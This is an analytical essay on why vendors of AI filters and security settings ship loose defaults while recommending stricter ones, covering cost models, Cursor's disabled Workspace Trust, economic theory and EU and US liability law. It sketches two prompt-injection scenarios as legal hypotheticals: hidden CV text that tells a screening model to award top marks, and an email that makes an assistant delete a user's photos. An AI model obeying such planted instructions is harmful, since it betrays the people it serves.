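| Party | Per harmless request blocked | Per harmful request missed | Strict | Middle | Loose |
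|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | $0.10 | $1 | $5,045 | $1,199 | $600 |
| Integrator | $0.20 | $4 | $10,190 | $2,798 | $2,200 |
| Customer | $0.20 | $20 | $10,990 | $5,998 | $10,200 |
| End users and others | $0.50 | $375 | $43,725 | $79,995 | $188,000 |
| Total | $1.00 | $400 | $69,950 | $89,990 | $200,999 |

The strict threshold has the lowest total cost, but the vendor and the integrator do best with the loose threshold, and the customer does best with the middle one. This can happen even if all three companies are careful and honest.

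If the vendor ships the loose threshold, the customer could save about $4,200 by switching to the middle one. But somebody has to find the setting, test it and deal with colleagues' complaints. If this work costs more than $4,200, the customer is better off keeping the default, even though it would have chosen differently at the start.

Negotiation between the companies wouldn't solve the problem either. Together they pay $0.50 for each harmless request blocked and $25 for each harmful one missed, so they would agree on the middle threshold. The other $375 of the cost of each missed harmful request falls on people outside the negotiation.

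In this example, the companies prefer a weaker threshold because they bear half the cost of false positives but only about 6% of the cost of misses. If each party's share of the cost were the same for both kinds of mistake, all of them would prefer the strict threshold, even though the costs would still be divided among them.

### When the vendor wants a stricter filter

With the other numbers unchanged, the vendor would prefer the middle threshold if each miss cost it more than about $3, and the strict one if each miss cost it more than about $27. Bad publicity could easily make misses that expensive. If one miss in 100,000 became a scandal that cost the vendor $3 million, the average miss would cost it $30, and the strict threshold would be its cheapest option.

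A vendor has less reason to ship a loose filter when the customer's help desk handles most complaints about wrongly blocked requests. If each wrongly blocked request then costs the vendor only one cent, the vendor would choose the middle threshold, even if a miss still costs it just $1.

A vendor can also choose a threshold that is too strict. Suppose a miss costs the vendor $30 and the chatbot serves people in distress, so each wrongly blocked request costs end users $5 instead of 50 cents. The middle threshold now has the lowest total cost, at about $141,000 compared with $296,000 for the strict one. But the vendor still prefers the strict threshold, because the people it turns away bear most of the cost.

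### Which motives are on record

Vendors have publicly stated some of their reasons for weak defaults. Microsoft cites interruptions to people's work, Google cites the safety of its models, and ServiceNow cites false positives and the need for testing. These are all respectable reasons, but companies have an obvious interest in giving reasons that reflect well on them.

Azure offers an asynchronous filter, which suggests that customers care about speed. But no vendor in these cases appears to have cited delay from filtering as its reason for a weak default.

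Vendors may choose a weak default to protect their benchmark scores, though this is only an inference. If a benchmark counts blocked questions as wrong, a model could lose its lead when its filter blocks even 2% of them, as Gemini's did in one test on images. However, a vendor could turn the filters off for its own tests and leave them on for customers, so this motive matters mostly when outsiders test a model at its default settings.

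Computing cost may be another reason for a weak default, though this too is an inference. A vendor that doesn't charge for its filter pays to run it on every request. Where the filter costs extra, as on Amazon's Bedrock, turning it on for everyone would mean billing customers for something they hadn't ordered.

Making a service easy to try may be the strongest of the undocumented motives. A developer who briefly tries two services will notice if one refuses a harmless request, but probably won't notice that the other would have let a harmful one through. This could explain a loose default during a trial, but it is a poor reason to keep that default once the application has real users.

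Integrators have similar motives. They may also find it easier to blame the vendor for a miss if they kept its default setting, so a cautious integrator has some reason to pass the default on, whatever it is.

The administrator who sets a customer's filter may have different interests from their employer. Colleagues will complain about every lost email, while an attack may never come, and if one does, the administrator can easily defend having kept a well-known vendor's default. A written recommendation weakens that defence somewhat, because an administrator who knew about it and ignored it is in a worse position than one who never saw it.

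### Cursor and the trust check it switched off

Cursor is an AI code editor that Anysphere built on Microsoft's editor VS Code. Microsoft ships VS Code with a protection called Workspace Trust. When someone opens a folder for the first time, VS Code asks whether they trust it, and until they say yes, it opens the folder in a restricted mode that stops code from running automatically. Workspace Trust is a permission check rather than a filter, since no classifier scores anything, but integrators can change its default too, and Anysphere switched it off in Cursor.

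A user raised the issue on GitHub in November 2023. According to *Cursor's Magic Comes with a Catch*, a post by the security company Imperva, the maintainer replied that the check was off by default and that users could turn it on. Imperva also contacted Cursor but had received no response when it published the post. Imperva's interpretation was that Cursor had chosen convenience over safety.

Cursor's own reason for the default became public in September 2025, after researchers at another security company reported the same weakness. Cursor told them that Workspace Trust disables AI and other features, according to Help Net Security's *Default Cursor setting can be exploited to run malicious code* (2025). Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025) advises teams to turn Workspace Trust on. Cursor replied that users could do this themselves and promised new guidance, but it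 didn't announce a change to the default.

The October 2025 version of Cursor's *Agent Security* said that restricted mode breaks the features people typically use Cursor for, and recommended a basic text editor for code they don't trust. It also described all the settings on the page as "default and recommended", so at that point the defaults were no weaker than the recommendations.

By November 2026, Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening* recommended that administrators enforce Workspace Trust on employees' computers, while warning them to use restricted mode only for truly untrusted code and not for everyday work. But the September 2026 version of Cursor's *Agent Security*, from a month after SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company, as Verdict reported, still listed Workspace Trust as disabled by default. Google weakened its advice on Gemini along with the default,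 whereas Cursor made its advice to administrators stricter and left the default unchanged.

Individual users can turn on the check by adding a line to a settings file. A company that wants to enforce it for everyone needs a device management policy. Cursor's *Identity and Access Management* presents such policies as part of the Enterprise plan, so some customers may have to pay more to follow the recommendation.

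Cursor's reason is valid but weaker than it first sounds. Restricted mode affects only folders that the user hasn't trusted, and anyone who clicks "trust" gets every feature. For most folders, this means answering one extra question. But a new user who gives the cautious answer can't use the AI features and may well uninstall the editor, while people who click "trust" every time gain little protection.

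Other companies have made different choices. Snowflake disables the agent in its coding tool until the user trusts the folder, accepting the drawback that Cursor wanted to avoid. IBM's AI editor, Bob, asks once per folder whether the user trusts it. According to IBM's *Workspace trust*, Bob then requires approval before any tool runs in an untrusted folder, which suggests that a restricted mode can limit an AI agent without disabling it. Another code editor, Zed, made restricted mode its default in December 2025 (Swanson, 2025, *Zed Moves Toward Secure-by-Default*).

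Cursor's users have asked for both fewer prompts and stricter defaults. The company's command-line tool does ask whether to trust new workspaces, and in the forum thread *--trust for interactive cursor-agent (or auto-trust new workspaces in CLI)*, a user who works with many folders asks for a way to skip the question. In *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*, another user complains that a default is too weak and says Cursor needs to put safety first. Two posts can't show which complaint is more common, but a company that loosens its defaults to avoid complaints about prompts may get complaints about safety.

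### Anderson on costs that fall on someone else

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) argues that security often fails because of bad incentives rather than bad technology. For example, when a customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal in the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, and meeting it was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually had epidemics of fraud, even though they spent more on security than American banks did.

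If this holds for filters, companies will set thresholds less carefully when someone else bears the losses from misses. American banks spent less but more effectively, so a vendor that had to pay for misses might improve its classifier instead of just making the threshold stricter. The argument assumes that victims can't easily recover their losses from the company. The evidence compares a few countries, whose banks may have differed in other ways.

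Anderson also explains why new software platforms often have weak security. Vendors compete for developers because more applications attract more users. Compulsory security makes developers' work harder, so a vendor trying to gain an early lead leaves it out and lets users deal with the consequences. This explanation applies only when a product becomes more valuable as more people use it and users find it hard to leave.

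If AI platforms work the same way, their defaults should be loose at first and become stricter once customers are locked in. ServiceNow did tighten its defaults as its product matured, but Google loosened Gemini's. Google may still have to compete for developers because they can switch between AI models fairly easily. This is a guess, and neither case supports the theory much, because it can explain both tightening and loosening.

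The third argument comes from the economist George Akerlof's work on used cars. If buyers can't tell a good car worth $3,000 from a bad one worth $1,000, and half the cars are good, they will offer about $2,000. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, and the price falls to $1,000. Buyers of AI products have a similar problem with filters, except that false positives show up in a trial and most misses don't. A vendor therefore gains more customers by reducing false positives than by reducing misses. This would change if independent testers regularly published both error rates.

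### Varian on relying on others

*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) treats reliability as something that benefits everyone, whoever does the work, so people are tempted to leave the work to others. How far they do so depends on how their efforts combine.

When the result depends only on everyone's total effort, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does the work and the others free ride. The same tends to happen when it depends only on the best single effort. When the system is only as reliable as its weakest part, the party with the least to gain determines the result, and extra effort by anyone else is wasted.

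Real filters combine settings in different ways. ServiceNow's prompt injection filter applies the more protective of two settings, so the best effort counts. Under that rule, the customer's middle threshold in the invented example would override a vendor's loose one. On Azure, only the agent's own guardrail applies, so a vendor's strict default has no effect if whoever built the agent chose a looser setting. An application that takes in text from users, documents and tools is closer to the weakest-part case, because an attacker can use any route that isn't scanned.

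Varian's analysis assumes the parties pursue their own interests, anticipate what the others will do and haven't agreed to share the work. A free rider in this model knows somebody else is making the effort. If OpenAI relied on FoloToy to make Kumma safe while FoloToy relied on OpenAI, at least one of them was mistaken. Better information could correct that mistake, but it wouldn't stop a company that was deliberately leaving the work to others. The model also leaves out customers who never open the settings page, since it assumes everyone makes a choice.

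### Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari on safety work done in two stages

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that makes a general-purpose AI system (the vendor) and a specialist that adapts it (the integrator). The vendor first raises the product's safety from zero to a level *v*, and the integrator then raises it to a final level *s*. In the model, safer products earn more, and the two companies share the revenue.

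In the simplest version, revenue equals *s*, the vendor's cost is *v*², and the integrator's cost is (*s* − *v*)². Because the costs are quadratic, each further improvement is more expensive than the last. If the companies split the revenue equally, the vendor's profit is *s*/2 − *v*² and the integrator's is *s*/2 − (*s* − *v*)².

Without any rules, each company adds 0.25, because any further safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The table compares this with two example sets of minimum standards from Laufer and colleagues.

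| Minimum standard | Vendor's safety level | Final safety level | Vendor's profit | Integrator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the integrator only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| 0.5 for the vendor and 1 for the integrator | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

In the second row, the vendor stops investing because it knows the integrator has to reach 0.49 anyway. The integrator does all the work and barely makes a profit, and the product is slightly less safe than it would be without the rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard for the integrator has this effect however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. The effect is larger when the vendor's share is larger.

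In the third row, both companies earn more and the product is twice as safe. They couldn't reach this result with an informal promise, because once the vendor had invested, the integrator would earn more by doing less than it had agreed. A binding standard for both companies solves this problem, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

For filters, the model suggests that a rule that binds only integrators or customers could encourage vendors to ship weaker protection. This result depends on strong assumptions: the vendor and integrator know each other's costs, customers pay more for a safer product, and the integrator can add safety but never remove it. Cursor removed a protection that Microsoft had included, so the model doesn't cover that case. A stricter filter can also reduce revenue by blocking harmless requests. Laufer and colleagues study another version in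 which the companies invest in both performance and safety. Weak rules can backfire there too, but the integrator still can't undo the vendor's safety work.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) assumes that the vendor suffers no reputational damage and has no liability for accidents. The vendor may still invest in safety, because the companies that use its model bear the losses and are willing to pay for a safer one. This argument fits vendors that sell stricter controls as part of a more expensive plan, but it fits Kumma less well because news reports named the vendor, OpenAI, as well as FoloToy.

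*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economics of accident law to argue that when several parties could each reduce a harm, a rule under which one of them bears none of the loss gives that party an incentive to do too little.

### Is the recommendation honest advice or an excuse?

A cynic would say that vendors publish strict recommendations so that they can blame customers later. To see how this could work with the invented costs, suppose that without the written advice the vendor would bear $4 of the customer's $20 cost per miss. Each miss would then cost the vendor $5, including its own $1, and it would ship the middle threshold. If the vendor can say that the customer ignored its advice, a miss costs it only $1, and it prefers to ship the loose threshold. With a loose default and advice to use the strict threshold, about 85% of customers would have to follow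 the advice before the total cost was lower than with a middle default and no advice.

But an honest vendor might write the same recommendation, because its customers differ in how strict a filter they need. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that users understand best how they will use an AI system, but may not know about limitations that companies earlier in the chain have found. Written advice is an obvious way to tell users about those limitations.

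A company can have both motives at once, and the wording of its advice is only a rough guide to them. Honest advice should help a customer choose, for example by saying who needs the stricter setting and what its drawbacks are. Cursor's advice on Workspace Trust does this. Meta's advice to add guardrails to Glimmer "as required or appropriate" is much less useful to a developer, though it could still help Meta in a dispute.

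In July 2026, Manifold Security reported that Cursor's command-line tool could run commands from a downloaded project before asking whether the user trusted it. Cursor fixed this within three days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*. It then closed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory. One reason it gave was that a user must first download or open a malicious project. Manifold replied that downloading projects is what the product is for. The quick fix suggests that Cursor took the problem seriously, but Cursor's explanation put much of the responsibility on the user.

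Mistral moderated its own chatbot with the same service that it left off by default for developers. This suggests that Mistral thought the filter was worth using when its own reputation was at stake, although developers' products may have different needs.

Internal documents from when the vendor chose the default would be better evidence. They might show staff discussing which customers needed a stricter setting, or how the company would defend itself after an attack. Such documents rarely become public without a lawsuit.

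The most practical way to test whether a vendor's recommendation is only an excuse is to check whether the vendor tries to get customers to follow it. Microsoft made its recommended email settings easier to apply with presets and a configuration analyser, which a company that only wanted an excuse would have no reason to do. This evidence would be stronger if Microsoft published how many customers still have the phishing threshold at level 1 and what it has done to reach them.

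## What the law says about who must choose the setting

The law partly determines whether a vendor that recommends a strict filter but ships a loose one can blame customers who kept the default. No law in the European Union or the United States appears to set a general threshold for AI filters, but several laws affect who must choose the threshold and who is liable if it was too loose. Most of these laws are new, and some don't apply yet.

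### Secure by default, from December 2027

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), comes closest to banning weak defaults. From December 11, 2027, manufacturers must sell software and connected devices in a "secure by default configuration" and let users reset them to their original state.

A manufacturer and a business customer can agree on different terms, but only if the manufacturer has tailored the product to a particular purpose of that customer and both sides explicitly accept them. A vendor that sells the same product to thousands of companies therefore can't avoid the rule with a clause in its standard contract.

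Products already on the market by that date have to comply only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards. Manufacturers can also release unfinished versions for as long as they need to test them, provided these comply as far as possible. That could matter for AI filters, which vendors often release as previews.

The Act is about cybersecurity, which EU law defines as protecting computer systems, their users and other affected people from cyber threats. A filter against prompt injection fits this definition well because an outsider is trying to change what the system does. A hate speech filter fits poorly because a model can insult someone without being attacked. A jailbreak filter is in between because the attacker is often a legitimate user. Lawmakers left safety risks unrelated to cybersecurity to other laws.

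Many AI products also run in the cloud. The Cyber Resilience Act covers a cloud service if the product's manufacturer is responsible for the service's design and the product needs the service to perform one of its functions. Other cloud services come under a separate directive. The table shows how the rule might apply to protections discussed earlier.

| Protection | Does it guard against cyber threats? | Does the Act cover the product? |
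|---|---|---|
| Cursor's Workspace Trust | Yes | Probably, because users install the editor |
| Microsoft's phishing filter | Yes | Unclear, because it is a cloud service |
| ServiceNow's prompt injection filter | Yes | Unclear, because it is a cloud service |
| The Gemini API's hate speech filter | Probably not | Unclear, because it is a cloud service |
| Kumma's safeguards against sexual content | No | Yes, but only for the toy's cybersecurity |

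If Cursor still ships with Workspace Trust off by default in December 2027, its maker may have to explain to a regulator why that configuration is secure.

"Secure" doesn't have to mean the strictest setting, and manufacturers apply the requirement based on their own risk assessment. But they must tell users which measures are necessary for secure use. A manufacturer that tells users they must turn on a filter for secure use will find it hard to argue that the product was secure with the filter off.

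Unfortunately, a vendor whose own advice might count against it could close the gap by deleting the advice instead of tightening the default.

### Data protection by default, which binds the customer

Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required organisations to process, by default, only the personal data they need for each specific purpose. The rule binds whoever decides why and how to use the data, which is usually the software maker's customer. The GDPR only encourages software makers to design products that help customers comply.

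A company that buys software with excessive data collection switched on must therefore switch it off. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, the manufacturer must make the default secure.

The GDPR affects log-only mode, though it doesn't require anyone to block harmful text. A filter that records flagged messages may store what employees wrote about their health or pay. The customer needs a good reason to keep those records and should delete them once it no longer needs them. This gives customers another reason not to leave a filter in log-only mode indefinitely.

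### When the AI Act turns advice into a duty

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides responsibility between the "provider", which develops an AI system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, and the "deployer", which uses it professionally. An integrator can also be a provider. Most of the relevant duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants.

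Suppose some applicants hide text in their CVs that tells the model to give them top marks. The provider ships the screening system's filter for such text in log-only mode and tells employers in the instructions to switch it to blocking, but one employer keeps the default.

Under the Act, deployers must take measures to ensure that they use a high-risk system according to its instructions. This employer would probably be in breach, because the Act turns what would otherwise be advice into a duty. But the instruction has to be clear. It would be hard to show that a customer had violated Microsoft's vague advice to start with a restrictive filter and relax it later.

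The provider could be in breach as well. It must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and can't rely on the instructions alone to address them. It must also make the system resilient against outsiders who try to manipulate it. It would therefore need a good explanation for why the filter didn't block by default, such as a high rate of false positives.

An employer can also become the provider, with all the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses another AI system for a high-risk purpose that the original provider didn't intend. Changing a filter setting probably isn't a substantial modification if the provider offered that setting and assessed it in advance, because the definition covers only changes the provider didn't plan for. Using a system for an unintended high-risk purpose is the easiest of the three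 to do by accident. For example, a company could become a provider by asking a general-purpose chatbot to rank its job applicants.

### What changed in 2026

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first date to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

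Systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly, even if the provider keeps selling the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. An older system with a weak default could therefore remain exempt for years.

The 2026 amendments also specify what the original provider must give a company that takes over its role: technical documentation, an explanation of known limitations and ways the system can fail, and access for testing. For a filter, this could include the error rates that vendors rarely publish. But the original provider has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which a vendor could do with one sentence in its terms.

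Since December 2, 2026, a new rule has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the rule if it markets a system for that purpose, or if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Lawmakers list content filters and guardrails on prompts among the possible safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

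For this kind of content, the provider must make sure the protection is good enough. A customer who uses a poorly protected system for another purpose doesn't violate the ban, even if the system produces a prohibited image by accident.

The ban doesn't mention default settings, but providers must consider foreseeable ways to get around the safeguards without significant technical changes. Switching off a filter with a single setting, as users of Stable Diffusion could, doesn't seem like a significant technical change. A provider that shipped an image generator with its filter off, or with an easy way to turn it off, would probably struggle to defend that choice unless the model had other strong protections. Providers must also respond when they learn that people are getting around the safeguards, but what counts as a reasonable response depends partly on how they released the system. The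 maker of an open-weight model can't be expected to fix copies it no longer controls.

### A customer who kept the default and lost her photos

Regulators enforce the rules above, mostly through fines, which don't compensate the person who was harmed. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation, and it treats software, including cloud software, as a product and AI providers as manufacturers. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

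The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 8, 2026. The text originally gave the date as December 9, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it to December 8. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software.

Suppose a company launches an AI email assistant in January 2027. Its prompt injection filter only logs suspected attacks by default, although the manual recommends blocking them. Marta, a private customer, never opens the settings. An email with hidden instructions makes the assistant delete ten years of her family photos, and a specialist charges her €2,000 to recover them.

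Marta can claim the €2,000 because the directive covers the destruction of data that people don't use for professional purposes. If she had lost the product photos for her online shop, she couldn't claim for them under the directive. Companies can't use it to claim for their own losses, so most of the customers in the earlier cases would have to rely on their contracts. The directive also covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not insults, discrimination or purely financial losses, so a family whose child had a sexual conversation with a toy like Kumma would probably need medical evidence of harm.

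Marta has to show that the assistant was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The company's most obvious defence is that it told her to turn on blocking. A court would take the manual into account, but under the directive, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts must also consider how people can be expected to use a product, including careless behaviour that isn't unreasonable. Given the research on defaults, the company could easily foresee that many customers would never change the setting. The manual could hurt the company's case, because it shows that the company knew about the risk and had a remedy.

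The company could argue instead that Marta was partly at fault. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's negligence, such as failing to install updates, contributed to the damage. But people usually get a notification about an update, whereas Marta would have had to look up this setting in the manual. The defence would be stronger if the assistant had offered to turn on blocking during setup and explained why, and she had declined.

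A third argument is that blocking would have stopped too many legitimate emails. This is the company's best argument, because the public can't reasonably expect an email assistant that blocks half of its mail. But the argument is weaker when the manual recommends blocking to everyone. A company that published its false positive rates and recommended blocking only to certain customers would have a stronger case.

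Marta must also prove that the default caused her loss. This may be easy if the filter was in log-only mode, because the log could record that the filter detected the attack and let it through. If she presents a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose the log, and if the company refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. Proof would be harder if the filter was blocking at a loose threshold and missed the email, because someone would have to test whether the recommended threshold would have caught it.

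The company can't reduce what it owes her by blaming the attacker, and it can't exclude its liability in the terms of service. For products sold after December 2027, the court could also presume a defect if the company breached the secure-by-default rule.

### If several companies were involved

Suppose the integrator, the company that sold the assistant, had bought the filter from a larger vendor. Marta could sue both, and if both are liable, she can recover the full amount from either. The vendor can avoid liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the assistant and not from the filter. This defense would work if the vendor shipped the filter in blocking mode and the integrator switched it to log-only. It would be less convincing if the integrator had kept the vendor's default.

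If an employer keeps a weak default and an employee suffers an injury that the directive covers, the employer's failure to change the setting doesn't reduce the vendor's liability to the employee, provided the product was defective. The vendor can still argue that the employer ignored its recommendation, but in a later dispute between the two companies.

A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that a product probably became defective only after it went on sale, but not if the defect came from software updates under its control. A vendor that loosened a filter through an update, or added a feature as Cass did with Tessa, could therefore be liable for the result.

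The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in it. A business that sells a chatbot based on an open-weight model therefore can't defend a missing filter by pointing out that the model came without one.

### Garcia and the claim against Google

The United States has no comparable federal law, and product liability is mostly state law. The best-known AI case is Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to fictional characters on the chat app Character.AI. She sued the company, its two founders, who had previously worked at Google, and Google itself.

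In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. Garcia's complaints about the design included that the app did not check users' ages and gave them no way to exclude indecent content. Conway also declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

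Google argued it hadn't made the app. But under Florida law, the maker of a component can be liable if the component was defective or if the maker substantially took part in integrating it into the final product. Garcia alleged Google had contributed to the underlying technology and supplied computing infrastructure. Conway found these allegations enough for the claim to continue. She didn't decide whether they were true, because at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are.

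In January 2026, Garcia, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle, on terms they didn't disclose. No jury decided whether the app was defective or whether Google was responsible. Conway's decision doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that a supplier can't count on an early dismissal. But Google's alleged involvement was unusually close. A vendor that sells the same model to thousands of developers through an API would have a stronger argument that it didn't help design any particular product.

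### The bus without a reversing alarm

An older case, Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses, is closer to the question of optional filters. New York's highest court decided it in 1999, after a school bus reversed into one of the bus company's drivers. The manufacturer had offered a reversing alarm only as an optional extra, and the bus company had decided against it because of the noise in its parking yard.

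The court ruled for the manufacturer and set out three conditions under which a maker can leave such a choice to the buyer. The buyer must know the product well and actually be aware that the safety feature is available. The product must be reasonably safe without the feature in some normal uses. And the buyer must be in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of going without the feature.

A bank whose security team tests a filter at several levels and picks the loosest would probably meet these conditions. An administrator who never opened the settings page wouldn't have been "actually aware" of the choice, and a family that bought Kumma had no setting to choose. A vendor that publishes no error rates may also struggle to show that its customers could weigh the risks. Courts don't appear to have applied this test to AI filters, and other states may use different rules.

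The injured driver lost her claim against the manufacturer because her employer had made an informed choice to do without the alarm, even though she hadn't made that choice herself. Under the EU directive, a decision by another party, such as the employer, doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defective product.

### California's rules for developers, modifiers and users

AB 316, one of two relevant California laws that took effect in January 2026, prevents a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The three verbs roughly match the vendor, the integrator and the customer. NEDA's complaint that its chatbot, Tessa, had gone "off script" would not be a defence for any of them. But defendants can still argue that someone else was at fault, so a vendor can blame a customer who ignored its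 advice.

The other law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which are designed to meet people's social needs. It requires the "operator", the company that makes the chatbot available to users, to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law places no duties on a vendor that only supplies the underlying model, and it doesn't specify how strict a filter has to be. The operator therefore has to choose the threshold, even if the vendor supplied the filter and knows more about its errors.

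### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply?

The economics of law offers a principle for assigning such duties. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the party that could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. Lawyers call this party the "least-cost avoider". In later work with Jon Hirschoff, Calabresi asked who is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of preventing it and then act on the answer. Under that test, a party that has a cheap remedy but doesn't know it is needed may be the wrong choice.

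Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vendor has 10,000 customers, and each would spend $500 to find, test and change a filter setting. The strict setting is right for 8,000 of them. If the vendor ships the loose setting, those 8,000 spend $4 million in total to correct it. If the vendor ships the strict setting, it spends $200,000 on the change and extra support calls, and the other 2,000 customers spend $1 million loosening the filter. The strict default is cheaper by $2.8 million, even before counting the customers who would never have changed a wrong setting.

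In this example, the vendor should ship the strict setting if it suits more than 52% of customers. If it suits fewer, a loose default is easier to correct, but the vendor might still prefer the strict one if a missed attack does much more damage than a blocked message.

For general-purpose defaults, the least-cost avoider (the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply) is usually the vendor, because it can change the setting for everyone at once and measure error rates across many customers. Microsoft describes its Standard email settings as suitable for most users, which comes close to conceding that it is the least-cost avoider for the gap between its default and its recommendation.

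The least-cost avoider is someone else when the right setting depends on how people use the product. For the Kumma teddy bear, it is FoloToy, which knew the bear was for children. For an unusual need, it is the customer, and for open-weight models, it is the host more than the maker. It is almost never the end user, because end users usually can't see the setting.

There are two main objections to relying on this principle. First, courts would have to estimate costs that even the companies may not know, and vendors have little reason to publish figures that could make them liable. Second, making the vendor pay for every missed attack can lead it to ship too strict a filter, as in the earlier cost example, and customers who expect the vendor to pay may take less care.

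Courts can limit the second problem by asking whether the default was reasonable for the customers likely to keep it, instead of holding the vendor liable for everything the filter misses. A vendor could then defend a loose default with evidence that a stricter one would have done more harm than good. It would have to collect that evidence before choosing the default, and its defense would be much weaker if its own manual recommended a stricter setting.

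## Vendors that made the stricter setting the default

A vendor that recommends a strict setting can make it the default, as Microsoft did with Azure's copyright filters in 2024. No vendor appears to have published figures on what happened after it tightened an AI filter's default. There is more evidence about three older protections, which Microsoft and Amazon had recommended for years before making them the default.

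| Protection | Old default | New default | Who got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's sign-in security defaults | A password is enough | A second proof of identity when Microsoft thinks it necessary | New customers from October 2019, some existing ones from 2022 |
| Microsoft's block on Office macros from the internet | A warning with a button to run the macro | A warning without the button | Office users on Windows, from 2022 |
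| Amazon's block on public storage | Customers can make stored files public | Attempts to do so fail until the customer removes the block | New storage only, from April 2023 |

### Signing in with more than a password

Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone app. Microsoft ran many campaigns to promote it to business customers, but in 2017 only 0.7% of those customers' monthly users had it. In 2018 Microsoft made it free for everyone, and over the next year the share rose to 1.8%. In 2019 Microsoft began turning it on for new customers in a package called security defaults. The share passed 25%, helped by changes to work during the pandemic, and reached just over 37% by November 2023. Microsoft attributes more than half of that use to security defaults.

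Microsoft tried advice, then a lower price, then a new default, so their effects are easier to compare. Lowering the price added about one percentage point, while the package accounts for more than 18 of the 37 points. Advice alone had clearly achieved very little, although this wasn't an experiment.

More than 80% of new customers left the package on, as did more than 94% of the existing customers who received it. Some of those who opted out were probably moving to Conditional Access, Microsoft's more flexible set of sign-in rules, and may have ended up with stronger protection.

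The 94% figure is less impressive than it looks, because Microsoft chose customers who were unlikely to object. Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, explained that the rollout would start with organisations that were a "good fit", meaning they weren't using Conditional Access, had never used the package, and weren't actively using the older sign-in methods it disables. Organisations that had never touched their security settings were likely to leave the new ones alone, whether or not they liked them.

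Microsoft also reported in 2023 that customers with the package had 80% fewer compromises than customers without it. Weinert had given the same figure a year earlier, but compared with all customers, including those with the package. Neither comparison shows how much of the difference the package caused. Customers without it include those that still depend on older sign-in methods, which would exaggerate its effect, and companies with stricter rules of their own, which would hide some of it. Because Microsoft rolled the package out gradually, it could have compared customers who got it early with similar customers who were still waiting.

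The package very probably helped. According to Weinert, more than 99.9% of hacked accounts lacked multifactor authentication, at a time when roughly three-quarters of users lacked it.

In 2013 Microsoft required a second proof of identity for consumer accounts. Many of its teams feared that users would hate it, but Microsoft says that customer retention improved by more than 5%.

### Office macros, blocked, unblocked and blocked again

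A macro is a small program inside an Office document, and attackers often send malicious ones by email. Office used to warn people about macros in files from the internet but let them run the macro anyway by clicking a button. Companies could already block these macros with a policy, which Microsoft recommended. Office now blocks them by default, much as that policy did, according to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*. Users who need a macro have to tick a checkbox in the file's properties, unless an administrator has marked the source as trusted.

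Microsoft began rolling out the macro block in a preview version on April 12, 2022. In early July, a user, Vince Hardwick, noticed that the block seemed to have disappeared and asked about it under a Microsoft blog post. Microsoft confirmed in the comments that it was rolling back the change, according to No Longer Set's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros*.

After a short pause, Microsoft announced on July 20 that it was resuming the rollout, in a notice quoted by ThreatDown's *Microsoft appears to be rolling back Office Macro blocking* (2022). The main version of Office got the block from July 27, and the slowest business version got it in January 2023. The only improvement Microsoft mentioned in the notice was clearer documentation, for example on what to do about files on a shared network drive. If unclear documentation was the main problem, Microsoft could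 keep the stricter default and give customers better instructions for making exceptions.

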